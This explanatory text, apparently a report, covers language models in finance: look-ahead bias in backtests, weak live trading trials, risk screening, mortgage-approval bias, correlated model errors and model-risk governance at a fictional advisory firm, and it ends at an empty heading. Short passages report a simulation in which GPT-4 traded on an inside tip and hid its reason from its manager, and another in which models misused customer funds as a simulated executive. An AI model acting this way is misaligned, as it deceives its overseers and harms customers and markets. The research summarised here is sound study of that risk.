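The problem depends on the task. It doesn't affect finding a company's name in an old article, because the right answer is the same whatever happened next. It can affect sentiment scoring, because a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may well label an optimistic 2007 article on housing "negative". This affects any attempt to show the value of sentiment scores on news from before the model's cutoff, even if developers have cleaned and dated that news correctly.

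*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, shows that testing a language model on a simulated past can be misleading. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to pretend that it was at an earlier date, its forecasts of American inflation looked as good as standard benchmarks. But the forecasts they collected in real time were largely inaccurate and out of date.

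### Ways to remove the bias

Researchers often hide company names, people's names and dates so that the model cannot connect a story to what happened next. Unusual details can still reveal the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from the transcript of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. It also identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

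Dehkordi and colleagues tested masking on short news items by asking each model to choose the right company from four in the same sector. Guessing only from how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time.

A model that recognises a company does not necessarily recall its share price, and recognition seems to have had little effect on this study's results. Restoring the names raised the best-known commercial model's coefficient only from 0.026 to 0.029. An open model that recognised the companies in only 32% of cases also predicted the price move that came before the market opened, but no later movement.

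A cleaner method is to test only on dates after the model's training data ends, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) points out that every new model release shortens the available period, and that models with different cutoffs share fewer dates for comparison. A firm using the newest model will have only a few months of clean data. The 2026 test by Dehkordi and colleagues has this weakness, because its models came out in September and October, after the test period ended. They plan to repeat the test on news published from 22 October 2026.

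The third possibility is a model trained only on text up to a given date. Developers can train in date order and save a copy at each point, so that a test on 2015 uses a copy that has seen nothing later. Bloomberg's abandoned first run also used date order, but not for this purpose. Date-limited models tend to be small because there is less text to train on, so when an ordinary model does better, it is hard to tell whether size or look-ahead bias explains the difference. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind, in which one research team attributed its large model's lead over ChronoGPT, a date-limited model, to size and not to look-ahead bias.

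The same paper found that part of Llama 2's advantage over RoBERTa, an older model, in predicting returns largely disappeared from 2021, before Llama 2's training data ended. If that part had come from Llama 2 memorising its training data, it should have lasted until the data ended.

Researchers who cannot remove lookahead bias can at least check for it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model's apparent accuracy depends on what it has memorised.

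### Backtests that did not hold up

Trading agents, which gather information and decide on trades autonomously, have produced some of the highest returns in backtests. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list FinGPT among the systems that have reported annual returns in double or triple digits. They tested five other agents, all running on GPT-4o, in the middle half of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose by 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but GPT-4o's training data covers only the first. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

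Comparing two periods cannot show that memory caused the whole drop, because the fading of news signals after 2021 would also have reduced returns. Two further experiments make memory a more plausible cause. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 answered questions about past prices and market reactions with an average accuracy of 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions did not change.

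In a fourth experiment, directly relevant to FinGPT's method, Li, Zeng and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two open models on news and prices of the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on dates inside that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. A developer who tests an adapter only on dates from its training period would miss this drop.

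Memory is only one of the ways to get a good backtest by accident. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, describe two others and built a testing system, FINSABER, to avoid them:

- Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist or are still in an index. The failed ones drop out, and the average return looks better than any investor could have achieved.
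- Data-snooping bias comes from trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the best. If a researcher tries 20 worthless strategies, the chance that at least one looks good at the usual 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Most published tests of trading agents were small. FinMem was tested on five shares for six months, and TradingAgents on three shares for three months. Li, Kim and colleagues recommend using at least three years of data to test a strategy that trades daily. They reran FinMem over its original test period, October 2022 to April 2023, with two versions of GPT-4o.

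| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem with GPT-4o | FinMem with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% |

FinMem beat holding Tesla in both reruns but did worse than holding Netflix or Microsoft. Switching between the two versions of GPT-4o changed the result on Amazon by 23 points, which suggests that much of the original success was luck.

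The team then extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 companies, including some that had been delisted. The advantages reported in the original papers largely disappeared. The agents bought too little when the market was rising and took heavy losses when it fell. FINSABER keeps later data out of the inputs but cannot remove it from GPT-4o's parameters, and most of the two decades falls before the model's training cutoff. The agents therefore did badly despite any help from the model's memory of the period.

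Dehkordi and colleagues give an example of data snooping from their own work. After the main test, they looked for conditions under which a signal lasted past the market open, such as a type of news or agreement between models. Of 75 combinations, eight passed a strict rule on the 2025 data, and the best trading version had a Sharpe ratio of 6.8 in one quarter. On the 2026 data, five of the eight signals changed direction and all the trading versions lost money after costs. An impressive backtest is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many versions the seller tried.

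### Tests of FinGPT-Forecaster

There is little evidence on how well FinGPT's own forecasting tool works. Djagba and Odinakachukwu tested FinGPT-Forecaster on three public datasets that pair news or social media posts with the later direction of the share price. It was right 47.0%, 48.5% and 52.8% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The scores they list for GPT-4 and FinMA were between 49% and 57%, so none of the three models did well.

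They also found that the Forecaster followed rising prices better than falling ones. In their simulations, buying on its positive forecasts worked better than shorting on its negative ones. Fine-tuning on a good year for the Dow Jones companies could easily produce this bias.

The test also has weaknesses. The paper's link for one of the three datasets leads to a collection of earnings-call summaries, so it is unclear which data the Forecaster received. The test also used single texts as inputs, whereas the developers had trained the model on inputs that combined a week of news with a company profile and price changes.

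In a December 2024 paper, also under the FinGPT name, Liang and colleagues reported better results for a different version, tested on 380 cases from 20 companies. Accuracy rose from 55% to 59% after they added more detailed price data and instructions, and to 63% after they grouped related news items. If the cases were independent, the standard error would be 2.6 points and 63% would be clearly better than chance, but cases from the same week are not independent, as with the Forecaster's training examples. Chance may also be too low a baseline, because a program that always answered "up" would score 60% if prices rose in 60% of the cases.

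Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the Forecaster's weekly forecasts that starts after its training data ends and subtracts trading costs. Until someone does, there is no good reason to expect trading on these forecasts to be profitable.

### Live and recent trading trials

A live trial avoids look-ahead bias completely, because nobody knows the outcome when the model decides. Several teams have run live trials, or simulations on very recent data, since 2025:

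- *StockBench* (2025) had agents trade large Dow Jones shares once a day over four months. Some made money, but they rarely beat simple baselines, even though the simulation charged no trading costs.
- *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days on shares and on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models that did well in one market did not do well in the other, and a high rank on general AI benchmarks did not lead to better trading.
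- In Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, while four of the six lost money.
- DeepFund, a real-time trial of fund management, produced losses even for leading models, according to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026).
- *LiveOption* (2026) tested agents on options, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share and can change much faster than the share itself. The typical return was negative in every task. When the researchers stopped showing the agents their current holdings, the average worst loss from a peak roughly tripled.

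None of these trials lasted long enough to prove much, good or bad. Since the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√*T*, a result is two standard errors above zero only if

*T* ≥ (2 / Sharpe ratio)²

| True Sharpe ratio | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | about 5 months |

A trial of 50 trading days could confirm a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio were at least about 4.5, which almost no fund sustains. Over two and a half weeks, the ratio would need to be about 9. Alpha Arena's winner may have had some skill, but one of the six models had to finish first, and its gain was likely to be large because the models traded with borrowed money in a volatile market.

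In a short trial, it is also hard to tell skill from exposure. An agent that happened to hold large technology shares in a good month for technology would look skilled, although an index fund would have done the same. *From Knowing to Doing* therefore splits each agent's return into the part explained by the market, the part explained by the style of the shares it held, and the rest.

A live trial is harder to repeat than experiments in most fields, because the same weeks of trading never happen twice. *AlphaForgeBench* reports that language models can choose drastically different trades from one run to the next, even with random sampling of words turned off, and calls single-run live trials statistically unreliable. Testers can measure how much of a result comes from the model's own randomness by running many copies of each agent over the same weeks. They can also run trials for longer.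 *LiveMACE* (2026), a simulated trading test in cryptocurrencies and American shares, has no fixed end date and gives each agent an account it cannot reset, so early losses carry forward.

A firm that wants to try such an agent can test it with simulated trades alongside its normal process, include realistic trading costs, and compare the results with those of an index fund and a simple trading rule. The table above shows roughly how long the test must run before the comparison is meaningful.

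### Conduct in simulated financial roles

A trading agent could also make money by breaking the law. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti and colleagues (2024) had language models play the chief executive of a financial firm. The models differed widely in their willingness to misuse customers' money to repay the firm's debts, and expected profits and the strictness of regulation affected their choices. In a simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure to perform. It often traded on an inside tip and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager.

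## Using language models in risk management

Risk managers at banks and investment firms work to keep losses within what the firm can bear. They estimate how much the firm could lose, set limits on what it may hold or lend, and watch the borrowers and counterparties (the firms on the other side of its contracts) that owe it money. They also work out how a bad scenario, such as a recession combined with a fall in house prices, would affect the firm. All of this needs facts that are often buried in long documents, and finding them is the part of the job that suits a language model.

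### Text work

A credit agreement usually contains covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping its debt below a certain multiple of its profit. Merriden Pumps, the invented manufacturer, has net debt of 3.0 times its yearly operating profit. Suppose its agreement sets a maximum of 2.95. Merriden seems to have broken its promise, but a definition eighty pages further on lets it add back the $4.1 million cost of closing a factory:

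$336 million / ($112 million + $4.1 million) = 2.89

If a model found the limit in a loan covenant but missed the definition it depends on, the bank might wrongly accuse the borrower of a breach. The best model on Vals AI's test of credit agreements scored 73%, so a credit analyst still has to check the definitions.

A model can also monitor news about every company a bank has lent to, which is more than a team of analysts could read. A warning about a borrower may come too late for a trader, but the bank can still refuse new credit or ask for more collateral after the share price has fallen.

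For stress tests, a model can draft a crisis scenario and list the borrowers it would hurt. Staff then turn the scenario into numbers, such as a 30% fall in property prices, and a numerical model calculates the losses. The drafts are likely to resemble past crises, because the model learned from text about them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that AI models may have particular difficulty with unprecedented shocks.

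Banks also screen their employees' emails and chats for signs of misconduct such as insider dealing. A language model can flag a message like "let's talk about this on your other phone" even though it contains no suspicious keyword. Firms that use AI agents need to screen the agents' messages too, since GPT-4 hid its reason for an insider trade from its manager in a simulation by Scheurer and colleagues.

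### Screening 10,000 items a day

Suppose a bank uses a program to screen 10,000 news items a day about its borrowers. Of these, 100 are material, meaning that a risk manager would want to act on them. The program catches 90% of the material items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not material | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
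| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The program flags 585 of 10,000 items for the desk to check and misses 10 material ones. Only 90 of the alerts, or 15%, are material, because immaterial items outnumber material ones by 99 to 1. At five minutes each, the alerts take nearly 49 hours to check, a full day's work for six or seven people. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the program scores 95% while one that never flagged anything would score 99%.

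The bank can change the balance by moving the threshold, the score above which an item becomes an alert. Let *p* be the probability that an item is material, *A* the cost of checking an alert, and *M* the cost of missing a material item. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > *A*, or *p* > *A* / *M*

If checking an item costs $10 and missing a material one costs $1,000, the bank should flag every item with more than a 1% chance of being material. If a miss costs $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

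A language model's score is rarely an accurate probability, so the bank has to test several thresholds on items its staff have already labelled. The table shows invented results for three thresholds, with the total daily cost of checks and misses.

| Threshold | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Alerts | Missed | Cost if a miss costs $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 169 | 30 | $4,690 | $31,690 | $301,690 |
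| Middle | 90% | 5% | 585 | 10 | $6,850 | $15,850 | $105,850 |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 1,582 | 3 | $16,120 | $18,820 | $45,820 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 416 alerts, which cost $4,160 to check, and catches 20 more items at $208 each. Lowering it from middle to low costs another $9,970 and catches seven more, at $1,424 each. The middle threshold is therefore the cheapest only if a miss costs between $208 and $1,424. A missed warning about a borrower that owes $50 million costs far more than one about a borrower that owes $50,000, so the threshold should be lower for larger loans.

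The calculation assumes that staff recognise every real alert. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten, which is plausible when five out of six alerts are false, the bank misses 19 items instead of 10. However, several outlets usually report the same event, so the bank may still learn of an event after missing an article about it.

Material items that the program fails to flag are hard to count. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged items are material, so a random check of 200 would find none about four times out of five. It is more efficient to start with borrowers that later defaulted and look at what the program flagged in the months before. The defaults must come after the model's training data ends, or look-ahead bias will make the program look more accurate than it is.

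### Estimating losses

The basic calculation for a loan is

expected loss = probability of default × amount owed at default × share the bank cannot recover

For a $20 million loan with a 2% chance of default in the next year and a 40% loss if that happens, the expected loss is $160,000. A language model can find the amount and the collateral in the agreement. The probability should come from a numerical model that the bank has fitted to past loans and checked against later defaults. Recent studies suggest that the probabilities language models give when asked are often poor.

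These studies usually report AUC (area under the curve), which for defaults is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri et al., 2025) tests three open language models on predicting loan repayment, without training them for the task, and compares them with LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

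| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.61 |

Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave a score of 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone. Only LightGBM had learned from past loans, so the test mainly shows how valuable a lender's own records are.

The prompt can make the result much worse. The first prompt in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) told GPT to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict its own repayment, and the AUC was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Training on credit data helps a lot. *LendNova* (2026) describes a language model that predicts defaults from the text of credit records. After six versions, its AUC was still 3.63% below the industry baseline. Its developers argue that it saves money on data preparation, but on a large loan book the extra defaults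 could cost more than that.

*Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) reviewed 60 peer-reviewed studies and called for more work on reproducibility, fairness, hallucination and standard tests. Without standard tests, a lender cannot tell whether a model's good published results reflect its quality or a set of loans that was easy to assess.

A language model can also explain a numerical model's predictions. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), language models put explanations of a credit model's predictions into words for 500 loans. Whenever the output had the required format, it preserved the explanation's ranking perfectly. The researchers had deliberately chosen the loans so that the credit model was wrong on half of them. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can be as clear as one of a correct prediction, so a loan officer should not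 treat a clear explanation as evidence that the prediction is correct.

### Bias and reworded prompts

A lending model can also treat similar borrowers differently. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each with a copy that kept the applicant's finances but moved the home to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then approved or denied both versions. The prompt gave the minority share of the neighbourhood's population but not the applicant's race.

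Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the White ones. The fourth model, Mistral, denied both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among the New York applications it denied in both versions, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White ones. A check of approval rates alone would have missed this difference. An applicant cannot dispute or fix "Other", and American rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

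The team then added instructions meant to reduce the bias. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction worked for every model. A reminder to comply with fair-lending law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Under every added instruction, Llama 3.1 began to cite credit history more often for the minority-neighbourhood versions, although the prompt contained none. A lender that rewords its prompt has to repeat its bias test, even if the new wording is meant to make the model fairer. The lender can also leave the minority share out of the input, although an address or postcode may carry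 much the same information.

The size of the gaps in real lending remains uncertain. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, which left the models with little besides the neighbourhood to distinguish borderline cases. The sample came entirely from applications that lenders had denied. The team also used a single prompt format instead of each model's own, which may have weakened the effect of the added instructions.

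A lender can run the same kind of test on its own system. It needs to count only the pairs in which the two versions got different decisions. If the model denied only the minority version in *b* pairs and only the White version in *c* pairs, McNemar's test uses

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

With 60 and 30 pairs, the result is 10. Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this model would need investigating. The pairs can also differ in the applicant's name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes such a test, with 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications using names associated with Black or White Americans.

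### When many firms use the same models

A bank can test its own system thoroughly and still lose money because other firms use similar ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Many financial firms rely on the same few models or data suppliers.
2. Their systems therefore give similar answers, including similar wrong answers.
3. The firms act on those answers, for example by selling the same bonds or underpricing the same kind of loan.
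4. Together they are large enough to move prices or weaken the banking system.

Suppose 20 funds each hold $50 million of a bond, and each has a 5% chance of selling on any given day. If they decide independently, four or more sell on the same day on about 1.6% of days. If they all follow the same signal, all 20 sell on 5% of days, and $1 billion of the bond reaches the market at once. Average daily sales are $50 million in both cases, so a supervisor who looked only at the average would see no difference.

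In lending, the same process works more slowly. The Bank of England's 2025 report describes a scenario in which many firms rely on the same open-source components or data, which contain an undetected error. The firms would all misprice the same risk and take losses at the same time. The report compares this to the years before the 2008 crisis, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced debt.

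If many banks run their payments or customer service on one supplier's model, a failure at that supplier stops those services at all of them. Something similar happened with cybersecurity software in July 2024, when a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted banks and payment services around the world.

### How far the evidence supports each step

Evidence for the first step is good. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many firms evidently use more than one supplier, which gives them some protection from an outage. About 100 firms completed a 2026 survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that these firms considered most important, according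 to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships, and only 24% of firms had a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times article.

Data supply seems less concentrated than cloud or model supply. In the regulators' 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to the news service FIN. An error by a single data supplier can still reach many firms. If a vendor leaves a closure charge out of Merriden's profit, every model that queries the vendor's database gets the same adjusted figure, whichever company built the model.

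In a simulation for *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the remaining parts correlated between models. The correlation was stronger among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may add less variety than it seems to.

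If each model's remaining part has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ, then the average of *N* models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The combined variance of several models has two parts, one that shrinks as the number of models grows and one that does not. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of a single model (σ²) at 0.021 and the part that does not shrink at 0.010, so even a very large number of these models together has about the same variance as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

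Some of the correlation is not error, because the scenarios also varied the recent price trend and analysts' views, and two models that react sensibly to the same trend count as correlated. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the statistical test probably overstates the evidence that capability is the cause.

For the third and fourth steps, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90, and language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and true value was then five to seven times as large as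 with random traders alone.

This is a severe test because every agent received comments with instructions to trade on the lower value, and nobody else in the market had better information. In a real market, a fund that knew the true value could profit by buying, which would push the price back up. The experiment is still relevant to systems that trade on news sentiment, because many of them read the same stories.

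Experiments suggest that language models are less prone than financial professionals to herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a classic experiment that had been run on financial professionals. The models followed their own private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But agents that don't copy each other will still trade alike if they interpret the same news in the same way, which the experiment did not test.

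Crowded trades occur in real markets, but the evidence does not show that language models cause them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds were using borrowed money to make similar trades in government bonds, and that their selling had contributed to a rise in French yields. It did not attribute this to AI, and other markets were little affected. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading programs briefly erased almost $1 trillion of share value, years before today's language models existed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that applied the usual measures of herding to live trading by agents, so nobody knows how much language models add to crowding.

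### Official assessments and counter-arguments

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, named dependence on outside suppliers and correlated markets among the main vulnerabilities in its 2024 report on AI. The staff presentation *AI and Financial Stability* (Oezcan, 2025) summarised the finding on adoption as "not yet transformational". The board's follow-up report of October 2025 looked at how to monitor these risks. It warned that limited data made them particularly hard to track, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

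According to the Bank of England's 2025 report, the International Monetary Fund asked people in the industry about the risks of generative AI in capital markets, and they most often named herding and market concentration. Their answers show what they worry about, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how they trade.

People still make most of the decisions, which is the strongest reason to think the danger is limited for now. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of firms used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She doubted that a person could realistically approve every action as agents spread. Human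 traders also add variety only if they sometimes disagree with the model, and those who read the same AI summary as everyone else may not.

Another objection is that firms use different data, instructions and time horizons. Agarwal and colleagues found that wording can change a model's decisions considerably, and *AlphaForgeBench* found that the same model could choose different trades from one run to the next. The variance from such random differences shrinks as more models trade, but the errors that the models have in common remain.

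AI might make markets steadier. The Bank of England notes that better risk management could leave fewer firms short of cash when prices fall, and so reduce forced sales. It also cites the Financial Stability Board's point that portfolios tailored to each client could reduce correlation. Whether markets become steadier depends partly on how well firms prepare for other firms' selling, which their own risk models may not include.

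Since June 2026, the Bank of England has described simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to study which features of an agent lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide limits that would stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

### Adapters on a shared base model

FinGPT's low costs suggest a possible remedy, in which each firm adapts an open model in its own way so that their systems become less alike. *Hidden in the Reasons* provides some evidence on this from Llama-Open-Finance, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for finance. Its average denial gap was about a quarter smaller than Llama 3.1's, but it went in the same direction and was also largest in New York. The fine-tuned version also cited insufficient cash more often for minority neighbourhoods in 8 of 15 combinations of state and group, which Llama 3.1 never did.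 Fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour without removing its main bias, so two lenders that each adapted Llama 3.1 might well share that bias.

Training data affects how similar firms' models are at least as much as the base model does. With FinGPT's price-based labels, every firm gets the same label for the same article, because a share has only one market price. If many firms trained on these labels, their models would become more alike even if they started from different base models. *Agentic Trading* (2026) makes the same argument about firms that fine-tune similar models on similar financial text. Models are more likely to differ if firms train adapters on information that others lack, such as a bank's own loan files or its analysts' judgements.

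An adapter can also differ from other models only because it is worse. Ross and colleagues found less correlation among less capable models, so a market full of old, small models might be more varied. But even with inexpensive adaptation, each firm still wants the most accurate model it can get, and the benefit of variety goes mostly to everyone else.

A firm that runs an adapted open model on its own machines can keep working when a commercial model's service fails, but it loses this benefit if it rents the machines from the cloud company that had the outage. A simple test could show whether adaptation also reduces shared errors. Several firms could run the same thousand labelled news items through their adapted models and the common base model, then compare which items each model gets wrong. If the models mostly get the same items wrong, adaptation has added little protection against shared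 errors.

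## Approving, supervising and answering for a model

A single firm can do little about errors it shares with the rest of the market, but it decides which models its staff may use and how closely to check them. Ashcombe Wealth, a fictional American investment advisory firm, has 40 advisers who serve private clients. It wants a language model to summarise fund prospectuses, the legal documents that set out a fund's strategy, fees and terms, so its advisers can compare funds faster.

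### From proposal to approval

Ashcombe starts with a written purpose. The model may summarise the prospectuses of funds on the firm's approved list, for advisers only. It may not rank funds, suggest one for a client or write to clients. The written purpose falls under the summarising level of consequence, but an adviser comparing ten funds may read only the summaries, and a summary that leaves out a drawback then works much like a recommendation. The firm should choose its controls for that more likely use.

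The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, gives its examiners similar advice. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what its failure could cause, how much it can do alone and how closely people watch it, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

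The next step is an inventory. Banks commonly keep one for all their models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Ashcombe's entry might look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Summaries of approved funds' prospectuses, for advisers |
| Level | Summarising, with the controls for recommending |
| Model | A commercial general-purpose model, version of 3 September 2026 |
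| Other suppliers | Cloud host, search software, vendor of the prospectuses |
| Instructions | Prompt, version 4 |
| Owner | Head of investment advice |
| Tester | A risk officer who did not help build the system |
| Last test | 12 October 2026 |
| If it fails | Advisers go back to reading the prospectuses |

Firms most easily neglect the list of suppliers. Any of the four can change the summaries by changing its product. The list also shows whether Ashcombe's other systems depend on the same supplier and would fail if that supplier did. Even if a supplier withholds its code or training data, the Federal Reserve expects a bank to understand a bought model's design and performance and to keep checking its results.

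A model's owner should not approve it. American bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for a review by people who know the subject, do not depend on the project's success and have enough standing to force changes. A small firm may have nobody who meets all three conditions and may need to hire an outside reviewer. If the business cannot wait for the full review, it can allow limited use in the meantime, for example by three advisers who still read every prospectus themselves.

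### How much a clean test proves

The tester then runs the system on Ashcombe's own prospectuses and checks each answer against the text. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the tester finds no errors in *n* independent checks. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

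*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model makes no errors in 300 checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. For a firm that asks 20,000 questions a year, a perfect test is therefore still compatible with up to about 200 wrong answers.

Any errors in the test raise the limit, and the firm then needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Errors found | Highest likely error rate after 300 checks | Checks needed to support a rate below 1% |
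|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The firm has to decide in advance how many times it will test the system. Suppose the system errs on 1% of questions, and the developers adjust the prompt after each failed test and retest it on 300 new questions. Even if the adjustments don't change the error rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten tests will have no errors (1 − 0.951¹⁰).

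The checks must also be independent. If Ashcombe asks 30 questions about each of ten prospectuses, an extraction fault in one document can spoil many answers at once. Statisticians correct for this with

effective checks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With 30 questions per document and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 checks are worth only 77, and a clean run supports an error rate below about 4%. One question about each of 300 prospectuses would be much better evidence.

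A test in which the model makes no errors is evidence only about the kinds of question it included. Suppose 290 of Ashcombe's questions ask for fees and past returns, and ten ask about the terms on which investors can withdraw their money. Ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% on withdrawal terms. The firm needs about 300 checks for each kind of question on which a mistake would be expensive, or it should tell advisers to read that part of the prospectus themselves.

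The people checking the answers also miss errors. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 answers supports an error rate below 2%, not 1%. Omissions are the hardest to notice, because the checker has to know what the summary should have included. It helps to list the essential points of each prospectus before anyone reads the model's summary.

### Logs, drift and re-testing

After approval, Ashcombe records each question, the passages the search found, the versions of the model and prompt, the answer, and what the adviser did with it. Without the passages, nobody can later tell whether the search missed the right text or the model misread it. The log will contain clients' details, so it needs the same protection as any other client file.

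The firm also has to watch for drift, a gradual fall in performance as documents, questions or the model change. For example, a risk officer could check 50 random summaries a week and raise an alarm if they find three errors.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as approved | 1.4% | 72 weeks |
| 2% | 8% | 13 weeks |
| 5% | 46% | 2 weeks |

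The weekly check catches a serious failure quickly, but the firm could take three months to notice that errors had doubled. Adding up the results over a quarter helps, because in 650 checks the firm would expect to find six or seven errors at the approved rate and 13 at twice that rate. At 20 minutes a summary, the checks take about 17 hours a week, which the firm should subtract from the time its advisers save.

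A change of model is the most common reason to repeat the full test. Ashcombe can keep its 300 questions with their correct answers and run them on every new version. If a new version corrects nine answers but gets three wrong that the old one got right, accuracy rises by two percentage points. The tester still needs to read the three new errors, because they could all concern withdrawal terms. The firm should replace some of the questions each time, or the developers will gradually fit the system to the test. It should also repeat the full test when it introduces a new prompt, search program, document type or use.

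### Risks that general safety filters miss

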